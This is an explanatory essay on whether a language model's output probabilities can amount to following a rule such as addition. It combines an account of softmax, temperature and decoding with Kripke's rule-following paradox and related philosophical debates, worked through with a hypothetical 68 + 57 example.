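# Whether a language model's output probabilities can encode a rule and not merely a tendency

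## What a language model outputs and what following a rule would mean

A language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, given the text so far. It therefore puts some probability on wrong continuations even where it nearly always produces the right one. When completing a sum, for example, a model typically puts most of its probability on the correct total and a little on several incorrect ones. One description of this is that the model follows the rule of addition and occasionally departs from it. Another is that the model merely tends to produce correct sums, as a coastal town tends to be windy, and that calling this tendency a rule adds nothing.

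Philosophers discussed a version of this problem before language models existed. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked in the *Philosophical Investigations* what makes one continuation of a number series the correct one. Building on that discussion, Saul Kripke asked in a 1982 book what fact about a person makes 125 the answer she ought to give to 68 + 57, given how she has used "plus" so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) surveys the debate that followed. Unlike Kripke's adder, a language model has an explicit probability for every answer, which makes it tempting to look for the rule in those probabilities.

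### Tokens, scores and probabilities

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or groups of digits. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how the network scores these tokens at a single step. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and each token i in the vocabulary has its own learned list, w_i. To get the token's raw score, z_i, the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, sums the products and adds a constant for that token, so the score is higher when the lists align better.

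Engineers call these raw scores logits. They can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a further function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Here K is the size of the vocabulary. The exponential of any number is positive, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero. Every model of this kind therefore puts some probability on wrong answers, and that alone cannot be evidence for or against its having a rule.

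A hypothetical model receives the input "68 + 57 =", and each possible answer is a single token. The logit for 125 is 4.50, the logit for 115 is 2.08, and two stray answers have logits of 0. All other tokens have logits low enough to ignore. The exponentials of the four logits are 90, 8, 1 and 1, which sum to 100, so the model's output distribution for this input gives 125 a probability of 0.90, 115 a probability of 0.08, and each stray answer a probability of 0.01. A person would get 115 by adding 8 and 7 to make 15, writing the 5, forgetting to carry the 1, and adding 6 and 5 to make 11.

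The figures are invented, but the one-token assumption is realistic for some models. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of how leading models of 2025 add, reports that GPT-5's tokenizer splits strings of digits into groups of three, so 125 is one token. Google's Gemma 3 makes each digit a separate token.

### From probabilities to an answer

A procedure called the decoder picks a token from the model's output distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so in the example it always picks 125. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. This is like drawing a random number between 0 and 1, where numbers up to 0.90 give 125, numbers from 0.90 to 0.98 give 115, and the rest give the other answers, so a draw of 0.93 produces 115.

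The randomness comes from the decoder. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the network's own computation is deterministic when the input, weights and numerical conditions stay fixed. The same prompt yields the same four probabilities each time, and the network assigns 0.08 to 115 even if a greedy decoder never outputs it.

Between the network and the draw there is usually one more adjustment. Temperature is a number T by which the decoder divides every logit before applying the softmax. Because exp(z/T) is the same as exp(z) raised to the power 1/T, one can get the result from the probabilities alone, and Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, prove the equivalence:

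p_T(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / (p(1)^(1/T) + … + p(K)^(1/T))

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2. Squaring the four probabilities gives 0.81, 0.0064, 0.0001 and 0.0001, and dividing 0.81 by their sum gives 125 a probability of about 0.99. At T = 2 the exponent is one half. The square roots are 0.949, 0.283, 0.1 and 0.1, and the probability of 125 falls to about 0.66.

| Temperature | 125 | 115 | Each stray answer |
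|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.663 | 0.198 | 0.070 |

Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so greedy decoding gives 125 at any temperature, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as T approaches zero. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) notes that at T = 1 the decoder uses the model's learned distribution unmodified. How often a model breaks a rule therefore depends partly on the temperature. An operator can raise the rate of dropped carries from under 1% to almost 20% without changing the network.

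Most answers take more than one token. The decoder appends each chosen token to the text, and the network then computes a new distribution for the next one. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If the model in the example handled one digit at a time, it might give 0.99 to "1", then 0.92 to "2" after "1", then 0.99 to "5" after "12", and the product would again be about 0.90. Trauger and Tewari note that the next-token probabilities therefore fix a unique distribution over whole texts. That distribution is too large to write out. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different texts of twenty tokens. The phrase "most probable output" also becomes ambiguous when an answer has several tokens or several wordings, a problem that one-token answers avoid.

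### Regularities and rules

*Weightless Normativity* (Kaplan 2018), a dissertation on law and language, uses eating cereal to illustrate the difference between a regularity and a rule. People eat cereal with milk and with a spoon. Using milk is a regularity, so eating cereal dry is unusual, while using a spoon is a rule of table manners, so eating cereal by hand is forbidden. For Kaplan, the mark of a rule is that a word of assessment, such as "impolite" or "impermissible", applies to what people do.

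A regularity is a pattern in what a system does, and calling it one doesn't imply that departures from it are mistakes. A rule is a standard that determines which outputs are correct, so any departure from it is a mistake. Suppose someone samples the hypothetical model a hundred times and gets 125 only 84 times. If the model's behavior is only a regularity, then the pattern is a little weaker than expected or the draw was unlucky, but no answer is a mistake. The occasional 115 is part of the pattern, since the model produces it about eight times in a hundred. If the model follows the rule of addition, each 115 is a mistake, and would still be one if it turned up eighty times in a hundred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke draws this contrast as one between what someone *will* answer and what she *should* answer if she means addition.

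115 is the wrong sum whether it comes from a language model or a random number generator. The open question is whether addition is the model's own rule or only a standard people apply to its outputs. Calling it the model's rule need not imply that the model has duties or reasons to care about arithmetic. Kaplan argues that law, language and games can consist of rules without necessarily giving anyone a reason to act. But he also holds that even these "weightless" rules depend on a rich set of attitudes, and he rejects attempts to explain them by behaviour or dispositions (what someone would do in given circumstances) alone. If he is right about that, a model's output distribution would fall well short of being a rule on its own.

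### Three ways to get 115

One possible source of the probability on 115 is a slip. A slip is an occasional departure from a rule that the system otherwise follows, and no rival rule produces it. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes how such slips could arise, based on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In this account, the network estimates the carry into a column as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down to a whole number. Noise sometimes pushes the estimate across a whole-number boundary, which makes the digit one too high or one too low. For the tens column of 68 + 57, the quantity is 1.5, so a dropped carry would mean that noise had pushed the estimate below 1.

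On that account, 0.08 is rather high for this sum, because 1.5 lies midway between two boundaries. Bie and colleagues found that carry failures were concentrated in borderline cases, where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10, and that these failures look largely, though not perfectly, independent of one another. If each borderline carry fails independently with probability p, a sum with n of them is correct with probability (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.08 and fifteen such carries, that is about 29%, so a model with a low, constant error rate per carry can still score poorly on long sums.

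A systematic error is the same mistake made reliably on the same kind of input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person called Smith who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. Kripke used such cases against the idea that a person's dispositions determine what she means. A model that made Smith's error would put most of its probability on 115 when given 68 + 57. The hypothetical model puts only 0.08 there, but it might make a systematic error on another class of sums, such as those in which a column adds up to exactly 10. Greedy decoding would then give the wrong answer to those sums every time.

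The remaining possibility is that the distribution comes from a mixture of rules, with the system following one rule on some occasions and a different one on others. "Add each column and ignore the carries" is a definite rule, which gives 115 for 68 + 57 and 28 for 19 + 19. A model that followed ordinary addition 90% of the time, followed the carry-free rule 8% of the time and otherwise produced noise would have exactly the distribution in the example. What counts as an occasion depends on how the model answers. If the answer is a single token, the network computes the same distribution each time and only the draw varies. If the model writes out its working first, an early sampled token can determine which procedure the rest of the text follows.

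Slips and a mixture can thus both produce the probabilities 0.90, 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01, so it is impossible to tell from these numbers alone which one produced them.

### Three candidates for the model's rule

On one view, the model's rule is the function that takes each input to its most probable answer, and the probability on other answers is noise. In the example the rule yields 125, and it would still yield 125 if the probability of that answer were 0.51. Changing the temperature does not change the function. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky make a similar distinction between a speaker's competence and her performance, and attribute many errors to limits of memory or attention. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, suggest that this distinction may also apply to language models, so that some errors need not show that a model lacks a competence.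 Decoding theory also offers support, since Trauger and Tewari show that, when the aim is one correct answer, a decoder that leaves any probability on a worse output is suboptimal.

Another candidate is the whole distribution. On this view, the rule assigns each input a set of probabilities, and here it requires a probability of 0.08 for 115. Sampling 115 is then not a mistake, but giving it a probability of 0.3 would be. The view has some plausibility because the standard training objective rewards a model for matching the next-token probabilities in its data, not just for ranking the right token first. Trauger and Tewari find that sampling is the right method for reproducing a distribution, and that a deterministic decoder does infinitely badly at this, by their measure, whenever the true distribution gives more than one output a nonzero probability. A defender of this view has to specify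 the temperature, since T = 0.5 and T = 2 give different distributions and hence different rules.

The third candidate answer is "neither", and there are several arguments for it. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, start from Kripke's invented function "quus", which equals the sum when both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has behaved as both plus and quus require. Training data are also finite, and Barman and colleagues argue that neither a disposition nor a probability distribution gives any reason to think that it extends correctly beyond the domain on which it was formed. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine can match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where others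 can evaluate and correct what one does. Millière and Buckner point out that a record of inputs and outputs is not enough evidence about the mechanism that connects them. If following a rule means arriving at the answer in a certain way, then neither the top answer nor the full distribution can establish that a model follows one.

### The order in which to judge a case

Before examining a model's probabilities, an investigator has to establish which standard applies to its answers and what makes that standard the model's own, because whether 115 is a slip depends on both. The investigator then has to choose whether to measure the top answer or the distribution at a stated temperature. The investigator also has to check whether the rule itself specifies probabilities, as a rule for imitating a fair die would, because a spread of answers may then be what the rule requires.

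Asking what a figure such as 0.08 reflects, and whether it has anything to do with carrying, is useful only after this. The next step is to test the model's behaviour by repeating the question, trying related sums such as 19 + 19, and changing features of the prompt that don't affect the total. Evidence from inside the network comes after these tests, because an investigator needs to know which rules the model might be following before she can look for their traces. She can reach a verdict only once she has all of this evidence.

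## Deciding what would count as a slip

An answer is a slip only if it breaks a rule, and it is the model's slip only if the rule is in some sense the model's own. Kripke's 1982 book, *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, contains the best-known argument against the obvious way to find such a rule, which is to look at what a speaker, here the model, does or would do if asked. Kripke argued against dispositionalism, the view that what a person means by "+" consists in how she is disposed to answer questions that contain it. Lane's *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox* quotes the version Kripke attacked, which for addition is roughly that "+" stands for the one function φ such that the person, when asked for m + n, is disposed to reply with the numeral for φ(m, n).

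### Kripke's objections and his remarks on machines

One objection is that a person's dispositions cover only finitely many cases. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to answer with their sum. Kripke redefines quaddition so that it agrees with addition for every pair of numbers she has any disposition to add, and gives 5 for the rest. Everything she is disposed to do then fits both functions. A language model's dispositions have a more definite limit, because the model can take in only a fixed maximum length of text. The number of sums within that length is enormous but finite, and a function that differs from addition only for longer sums matches the model's behaviour as well as addition does.

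Another objection concerns reliable mistakes, such as Smith's dropped carries. If by "+" she means whatever function she is disposed to compute, then she means addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer to 19 + 19. The dispositionalist can't say, as most people would want to, that Smith means addition and gets it wrong.

Kripke also objects that a disposition determines what someone will answer, not what she should answer. Philosophers disagree about how much this objection proves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accept that a meaningful expression has conditions for correct use, but many deny that meaning places speakers under obligations. A slip requires only an incorrect answer, so 115 can be a slip even if the model had no duty to give a different answer. Lane thinks a dispositionalist can answer this objection even for people, because anyone who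 wants to communicate has a practical reason to be consistent. The objections from finitude and from mistakes don't depend on obligation, so they apply to models more easily.

Kripke considered someone who builds an adding machine and says that by "+" she means the function it computes. The machine is finite, as she is, and it can break. If a gear slips or a wire melts, the machine may print a number that is not the sum, but physically it has only done what an object in that condition does. Calling the output a malfunction compares it with a program the machine ought to have run, and for Kripke that program comes from the designer's intentions. If the same machine had fallen from the sky, nothing in its parts would determine which of its movements were malfunctions. Even if there is a designer, the sceptic can ask what makes it true that she intended addition and not quaddition.

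Appealing to a designer is even harder with a language model. Its engineers wrote a training procedure and the code that runs the network, but nobody wrote a routine for adding. When the network gives 115 a probability of 0.08, it may have carried out every multiplication exactly as the code requires. In that case it hasn't malfunctioned relative to the code, though it may have relative to the product, if the company meant to sell a system that adds correctly. Inspecting the network more closely would not show which of these intentions should count.

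### Treating the most probable answer as the right one

Other people have to guess a person's dispositions from a limited record. With a model, an investigator who has access to the output probabilities can compute them for a sum that nobody has ever asked. This suggests a way to repair dispositionalism. Let the model's function be

f(x) = the answer y for which p(y | x) is highest

where p(y | x) is the probability of answer y given question x. An output is a slip whenever it differs from f(x), and the slip rate for that question is 1 − p(f(x) | x). For 68 + 57, the function gives 125, so 115 and the stray answers are all slips and the slip rate is 10%.

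This definition lets the investigator identify errors without referring to addition. A dilemma of Lane's shows why that is valuable. He imagines a speaker, Gertrude, who is disposed to answer some sums correctly. For others she gives a number that is one too high, rolls her eyes, or sneezes because she heard "57". If all of these dispositions determine what she means by "+", she does not mean addition. The dispositionalist can exclude the odd ones by adding "other things being equal", but then has to say when other things are unequal. Lane suspects that the only answer is "when she fails to give the sum", which explains correctness in terms of correct responses. Ranking answers by probability avoids this circularity when the errors are scattered. If Gertrude's answer to each question were one too high one time in twenty, the sum would still be her most probable answer, and the definition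 would exclude the errors without mentioning addition.

The definition fails when the errors are consistent. If "57" always makes Gertrude sneeze, a sneeze is her most probable response to 68 + 57, so it counts as correct. The same problem arises for a model that drops carries as Smith does. Suppose that for 19 + 19 it gives 28 a probability of 0.95 and 38, the true sum, a probability of 0.03. By the definition, 28 is correct, and the model slips on the rare occasions when sampling produces 38. More samples would not help, because they would only estimate the 0.95 more precisely.

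Another problem with this definition is that a model giving one-token answers under greedy decoding could never slip, whatever it answered. Wittgenstein objected to a similar idea in the *Philosophical Investigations*, arguing that if whatever is going to seem right to someone is right, then we can't talk about "right". Sampling leaves room for error under this definition, but only because the decoder draws at random.

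It is also unclear why the top answer should set the standard for correctness. Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, a survey of recent work on Kripke's problem, reports an objection by Guardo called the Privilege problem. Guardo argues that dispositionalists have no justification for letting one set of dispositions determine content while disregarding a wider set that includes the apparent mistakes. Someone who defends the top answer can at least reply that she chose it because it was the most probable, without looking up the sum. But a probability measures only how common an answer is, and uncommon behaviour, such as eating cereal dry, need not break any rule.

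### Normal conditions and wider dispositions

Dispositionalists usually deal with mistakes by restricting the conditions under which a disposition counts. Someone who adds badly when drunk may add well when sober, and on this approach only her sober dispositions determine what she means. Jared Warren's "Killing Kripkenstein's Monster" (2020) develops a sophisticated version, in which a speaker means addition if she has a general and stable disposition to answer with the sum in normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing inside or outside the speaker is interfering with her cognitive functioning. The disposition is general if she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of such situations.

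Whether a sampled model could qualify depends on the meaning of "stable", which commentators explain differently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, the ratio of other answers to sums has to approach zero as the number of questions grows. A model that gives the sum with a probability of 0.90 on every draw fails, because its ratio settles at about 0.11. In Reiland's version, checking and rechecking has to produce the same response. Suppose that rechecking means drawing five answers and keeping the majority. The probability that at least three of the five are 125 is

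10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991

so the model would come close to passing. But the model that drops carries would do even better with 28.

Warren would therefore have to say that something is interfering with the carry-dropping model. Miller and Sultanescu, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, doubt that he can do this without circularity. Someone who reliably answers with the sum in normal situations might mean addition and be right, or might mean a function like quaddition and be wrong. The description of normal situations has to rule out every such alternative to addition, and there are infinitely many. Miller and Sultanescu ask how it could do so without stating that the speaker means addition. For a model, one could define normal conditions as undamaged hardware, an ordinary prompt and a temperature of 1. That definition is not circular, but a network that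 has learned to drop carries still answers 28 under those conditions. Adding "and no carry is lost" would exclude this network, but it assumes that carrying is correct.

Simon Blackburn responded to the finitude objection by arguing that dispositions can cover situations that will never arise. An ordinary glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Blackburn suggests that a person's disposition likewise covers numbers too large for her to handle, because there is an answer she would reach by repeating the procedures she already uses. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass could break there without any change in its nature, whereas the adder would need something like a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody takes this to show that she could become world champion.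 Miller and Sultanescu add that to "use a procedure" is already to follow a rule, which is what Blackburn needs to explain.

Warren answers the problem of finitude by building complex dispositions out of simple ones. A model that writes out its working fits this picture better than one that answers in a single step, because it can repeat the simple step of adding one column. Only testing can show whether real models keep adding correctly beyond the lengths they were trained on. Even if they do, engineers can extend the working space only to a finite length, and Kripke's sceptic can place the divergence from addition beyond it.

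Lane's main objection applies whether or not the dispositionalist restricts the conditions. A disposition to answer "125" is a disposition to produce the same sign on different occasions, so something has to make two marks or noises count as the same sign. Wittgenstein made the point with the series 2, 2, 2, which a person can continue only if they know what counts as writing the same figure again. Lane argues that this also requires a rule, so a dispositionalist who takes repeated signs for granted has assumed one of the rules he set out to explain.

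Each of a language model's tokens is a numbered entry in a fixed vocabulary, which seems to settle this, but the vocabulary makes finer distinctions than an investigator wants. "125" and "one hundred and twenty-five" are different token sequences, and someone has to decide that they are the same answer before working out which answer is most probable. Reiland doubts that Lane's objection extends from words to mental symbols, because a mind is probably not guided by a rule when it uses the same symbol twice. A defender of models could say the same about a network's internal states.

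Reiland also distinguishes a dispositional account of what someone means by a word from one of what a mind represents. The first must explain how the meaning guides her use of the word and makes that use rational from her point of view, which Reiland thinks dispositions can't do. He thinks the second doesn't have to meet this requirement, although the finitude and mistake problems remain. Saying that a network represents addition is therefore a weaker claim than saying that it follows the rule of addition as a person does. Both claims still need an account of what makes 28 a misapplication of addition rather than a correct application of something else.

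### Competence and performance

The linguists' distinction between competence and performance seems to suit this problem. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, takes his definitions from the psychologist Chaz Firestone, who applied the distinction to comparisons between humans and machines. Competence is a system's underlying knowledge, meaning the internal rules and states that explain a capacity, and performance is its outward behaviour. Because some critics think that only humans have knowledge, Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, prefer a definition that doesn't mention it. They define performance as how closely behaviour meets a normative standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

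Their definition avoids the circularity that threatens Warren's account because the experimenter supplies the standard, rather than deriving it from the system's behaviour, and then tests whether the system has the capacity to meet it. However, competence in this sense doesn't determine which standard is right. For example, a model that reliably drops carries may be incompetent at addition but perfectly competent at carry-free addition.

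Once a standard is set, the distinction helps explain why a competent system might fail to meet it. Millière and Rathkopf describe several causes, which they call auxiliary factors. One is an irrelevant demand in the task. They cite Hu and Frank, who tested whether models distinguish "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence is better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two, because the question also requires an explicit judgement about grammar.

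Too little computation can also cause a slip. Huginn-0125 is an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing many times before answering. In one test, it had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who was making lamps from glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few repetitions, the model gave "jars" a higher probability than the correct answer, "glow sticks", but after more repetitions the order reversed. The most probable answer can therefore depend on the number of repetitions, even with the same weights and question, so a definition of slips based on that answer has to specify this number too.

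Millière and Rathkopf also include interference, in which a network has learned a general method but another process disrupts it. In studies of small networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic where the total wraps around, as on a clock), memorized answers continued to lower scores after a general method had formed. They also count cases where a second, cruder algorithm causes the error. A network competent at addition could therefore fail because it mixes rules, which would be a performance error but not a slip.

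*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) draws a simpler distinction, treating the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text as its competence and what it does when prompted as its performance. The 0.08 probability on 115 is then part of the model's competence and can't be dismissed as noise added later. The proposal works best with comparisons. A model that gives 125 a higher probability than 115 has ranked the two correctly, however much probability it leaves on 115, but the investigator still has to know which should rank higher.

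Yetman argues that behaviour alone can't establish competence. In his example, Maha is driving home from work when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She arrives home with them. She may have used a map, tried every route, or turned right whenever she could because she finds right turns more comfortable. In the last case her driving conforms to the rule "take every right turn", but she doesn't drive that way because of the rule, which for Yetman would require her to represent it. If she had failed to collect the children, she might still have had an accurate map but met a closed road. Likewise, a model's correct answer of 125 could come from a representation of addition or from a shortcut, and a wrong answer of 115 doesn't prove that the representation is missing. Yetman concludes that researchers need evidence from inside the network.

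A defender of a model's competence could blame every failure on some auxiliary factor, which would make the claim impossible to disprove. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) suggest a reasonable limit: a failure counts against a capacity unless an explanation at least as good leaves the capacity in place. Their example is a model that miscounts the letter "r" in "strawberry". The model receives the word as a few tokens and has no direct access to its letters, so they compare the failure to a limit of perception. Noise at borderline carries would similarly explain 115, provided that the errors do occur at such carries.

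People are given the same allowance. As Grzankowski and colleagues point out, people predictably judge some conjunctions to be more probable than one of their parts, but psychologists don't conclude that people can't reason about conjunctions. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against overlooking performance errors in humans while demanding near-perfect scores from neural networks. It leaves open whether to excuse more of the models' errors or count more of the humans'. Either way, a reliable error isn't automatically the system's rule, although the top-answer definition implies that it is.

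### Brandom and the many regularities in a record

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom raised a more general difficulty with defining a mistake as an act that breaks the regularity in earlier acts. Any finite series of acts fits many regularities, and whatever comes next will continue some of them and break others. The record alone therefore doesn't determine which acts are mistakes, and anyone who calls an act a mistake has already chosen the pattern she thinks the acts should have followed.

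Suppose a model is asked for 68 + 57 a hundred times and answers 125 ninety times, 115 eight times and something else twice. The pattern "answer 125" fits these answers with ten exceptions, while "answer 125 nine times in ten" fits with none. A list specifying the answer to each sample also has no exceptions, and it fits more exactly than either pattern. Nobody would propose the list as the model's rule, but closeness of fit is no reason to reject it. Looking at the underlying probabilities instead of the samples doesn't help either, because the model had some disposition to give every answer it gave.

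David Lewis thought that some patterns are more eligible than others. Addition, unlike quaddition, treats large and small numbers alike, so an interpreter should prefer it as the more natural function. Boghossian objects that no clear notion of naturalness covers both the properties that matter to physics and mathematical functions. Even if one did, it would help little with the answer 115, because the rule "add each column and ignore the carries" is at least as uniform as ordinary addition and arguably simpler. A preference for natural functions therefore gives no reason to count a reliably dropped carry as an error.

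Brandom argues instead that standards come from a social practice in which people treat one another's acts as correct or incorrect and hold one another to account. These assessments can also be mistaken, and other participants can challenge them, so an act is not correct merely because others approve of it. If it were, the account would only replace a regularity in acting with a regularity in approving. Brandom accepts that he explains norms in terms of further norms and never reduces them to behaviour alone, which a dispositionalist will see as giving up on the explanation.

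Lane also denies that an object follows a rule merely by tracing a pattern, but he requires instead that it act partly because it is aware of the rule. Neither requirement is easy to test with a model. If a user tells a model that 115 is the wrong answer to 68 + 57, its next answer may change. Brandom requires more than this response to correction, because participants in his account also keep track of what they and others are committed to and can demand reasons in return. A model's probabilities for 68 + 57 have no bearing on whether it does this.

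### What a perfect score leaves open

Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that a future model could get every case right under some set of test conditions and still not have learned addition. Because it learned from finitely many examples, what it learned may differ from addition somewhere outside the tests. They imagine a model for which 2 + 2 is 4 except on line 1389 of a proof, where it is 5. No amount of testing 2 + 2 elsewhere would reveal this.

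Tanswell and Berg assume that language models do not follow rules at all, so they don't claim that such a model follows a deviant one. Their example is a random number generator that happens to produce 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14. The sequence accords with "add 2", although the generator isn't following that rule. Their argument requires only that a record of correct answers be compatible with many continuations.

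If a model answers 10,000 randomly chosen sums without an error, an investigator can be 95% confident that its error rate on sums chosen in the same way is below about 0.03%, since 0.9997^10,000 is about 0.05. This bound doesn't apply to sums in other settings. With access to the probabilities, she could check line 1389 directly if she thought to, but she couldn't check every context in which a sum could occur. If she found a 5 at line 1389, the earlier correct answers wouldn't settle whether it was a slip in addition or the expected output of a pattern like addition but with an exception.

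An obvious objection is that a mathematician has also seen only finitely many sums, and her colleagues can't rule out that she will write 5 tomorrow. Tanswell and Berg reply that they aren't making a general sceptical argument. Humans share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that such divergences among them are rare and easy to correct. Language models don't share that biology or form of life, and they hold that experience already shows models responding in strange and unpredictable ways. Tanswell and Berg conclude that divergence is a real possibility for models, not just a logical one.

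This reply depends partly on evidence that is going out of date. Much of the erratic behaviour they describe comes from tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they acknowledge that later models do much better. If decades of use showed that divergences in models were also rare and easy to correct, experience would give us reason to trust them, leaving only the differences in biology and culture. Those differences might still matter, because they give us reason to expect people to generalize alike in cases nobody has tried. But they would then affect only how confident an observer should be about new cases, and would not show that a person has a rule and a model lacks one.

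### Choosing a standard for 115

An investigator can still judge an answer despite these arguments, but she must state where her standard comes from. She could use the designers' aim, though that can change during development. If engineers train a model only to match the text in its data, and about one in twelve completions of "68 + 57 =" in that text is 115, then they want the model to give 115 a probability of about 0.08. If they later train the model to give correct answers, each 115 fails to meet the new aim, even if its probability hasn't changed.

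The user's standard depends on the request. Someone checking a bill wants the correct sum, 125, so 115 is a mistake. A teacher might instead ask what a pupil who forgot to carry would write, and then 115 is the right answer. This standard is enough to decide whether an output is useful, but it gives no reason to attribute the rule to the model, since the user could judge dice rolls by the same standard.

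A community's standard is arithmetic as people teach and practise it, and 115 is wrong by that standard whoever produces it. Kripke adds that the community will say someone means addition when her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases, and her wrong answers look like failures in a shared procedure rather than bizarre answers like 5. The hypothetical model meets this criterion fairly well, because it usually answers 125, and 115 is what a person gets by forgetting to carry. But Kripke doesn't specify how often is enough, and it's unclear whether a community should call a model that always drops carries a bad adder or not an adder at all.

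If correctness is defined by the model's most probable answer, or mode, then 115 is a slip when its probability is 0.08 and correct when its probability is 0.90. The mode is a poor definition of correctness, but it is useful information about the model, especially alongside an outside standard. The table combines the mode with ordinary arithmetic.

| | The output is the model's most probable answer | The output is some other answer |
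|---|---|---|
| **Correct by arithmetic** | Ordinary success: 125 from the hypothetical model | Correct against the model's own tendency: 38 from the model that drops carries |
| **Incorrect by arithmetic** | Possible systematic error: 28 from the model that drops carries | Possible slip: 115 from the hypothetical model |

The entry for 115 says only "possible" because a mixture of rules would put the answer in the same place.

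## Choosing which part of the distribution to call the rule

Placing 115 and 28 in that table required knowing the model's most probable answer. When every answer is one token, an investigator can read that answer from the output distribution. When answers run to several tokens, "the most probable output" can mean three things. The greedy text is the one produced by choosing the most probable token at each step. The most probable whole text is the one whose token probabilities have the highest product. The modal answer is the one with the highest total probability across all the texts that lead to it.

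### Where the three come apart

Suppose the first token of a text is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the text can continue in two equally likely ways, so each of those whole texts has a probability of 0.30. After B, it can continue in only one way, so that text has a probability of 0.40. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.30, even though the most probable text starts with B. It fixes the first token before the network computes probabilities for the second, so it never compares whole texts.

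The modal answer can differ from both the greedy output and the most probable whole text. Suppose a model answers "What is 68 + 57?" in a sentence. One opening token, with probability 0.4, always leads to the answer 115. Six other opening tokens, each with probability 0.1, lead to 125 in slightly different words. Greedy decoding gives 115, and the most probable whole text also ends in 115. But sampling at T = 1 gives 125 six times in ten, so 125 is the modal answer.

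At T = 0.5 the decoder squares these probabilities before rescaling them. The opening that leads to 115 gets 0.16 and the other six get 0.01 each, so the probability of 115 is 0.16/0.22, or about 0.73.

| Temperature | 115 (one opening) | 125 (six openings together) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Temperature never reorders the tokens at a single step, so it didn't change the ranking when every answer was one token. It can still change the modal answer here, because it rescales each token's probability before we add up the probabilities of the texts that give the same answer. The two answers tie at a temperature of about 0.77. An operator who lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5, hoping for more careful arithmetic, would get a model that usually drops the carry. Setting the temperature is therefore part of choosing which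 distribution to study, and "the model's modal answer" means little without a stated temperature.

With slightly different numbers, the greedy text, the most probable whole text and the modal answer give three different results. Suppose one opening has a probability of 0.35 and splits evenly into two texts that both answer 115. Another has a probability of 0.25 and leads to a single text that answers 135, as if the model had carried 2 instead of 1. Four more have a probability of 0.10 each and lead to 125. The greedy text then answers 115, the most probable whole text answers 135 with a probability of 0.25, and the modal answer is 125 with a total probability of 0.40.

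One might hope that a low enough temperature would at least lead to the most probable whole text. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call a related idea a common misconception and prove it false. They compare low-temperature sampling with what they call the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole text to a power α above 1 and then rescales. Researchers call this sharpening, because it shifts probability towards texts that were already likely. In choosing the next token, the two methods weight it by

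low temperature (T = 1/α): (sum of the probabilities of all texts that continue from it)^α

power distribution: sum of (the probability of each such text)^α

With α = 4, low-temperature sampling weights token A by 0.6⁴ and token B by 0.4⁴, so A has a probability of about 0.84. The power distribution weights A by 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ and B by 0.4⁴, so A has a probability of only about 0.39. As α grows, low-temperature sampling approaches the greedy text, while the power distribution approaches the most probable whole text.

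The most probable whole text is a poor candidate for the rule whenever answers vary in length. Each further token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so short texts have an advantage unrelated to correctness. Fifty tokens of correct working, each with a probability of 0.95, have a combined probability of 0.95^50, or about 0.077. A bare "115" with a probability of 0.08 would be more probable. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) saw something like this in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, when they trained models to match the models' own power distributions. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had only learned to predict text, collapsed into texts that were far too short. The version also trained on instructions did not collapse, which they attribute to its stronger habits about length.

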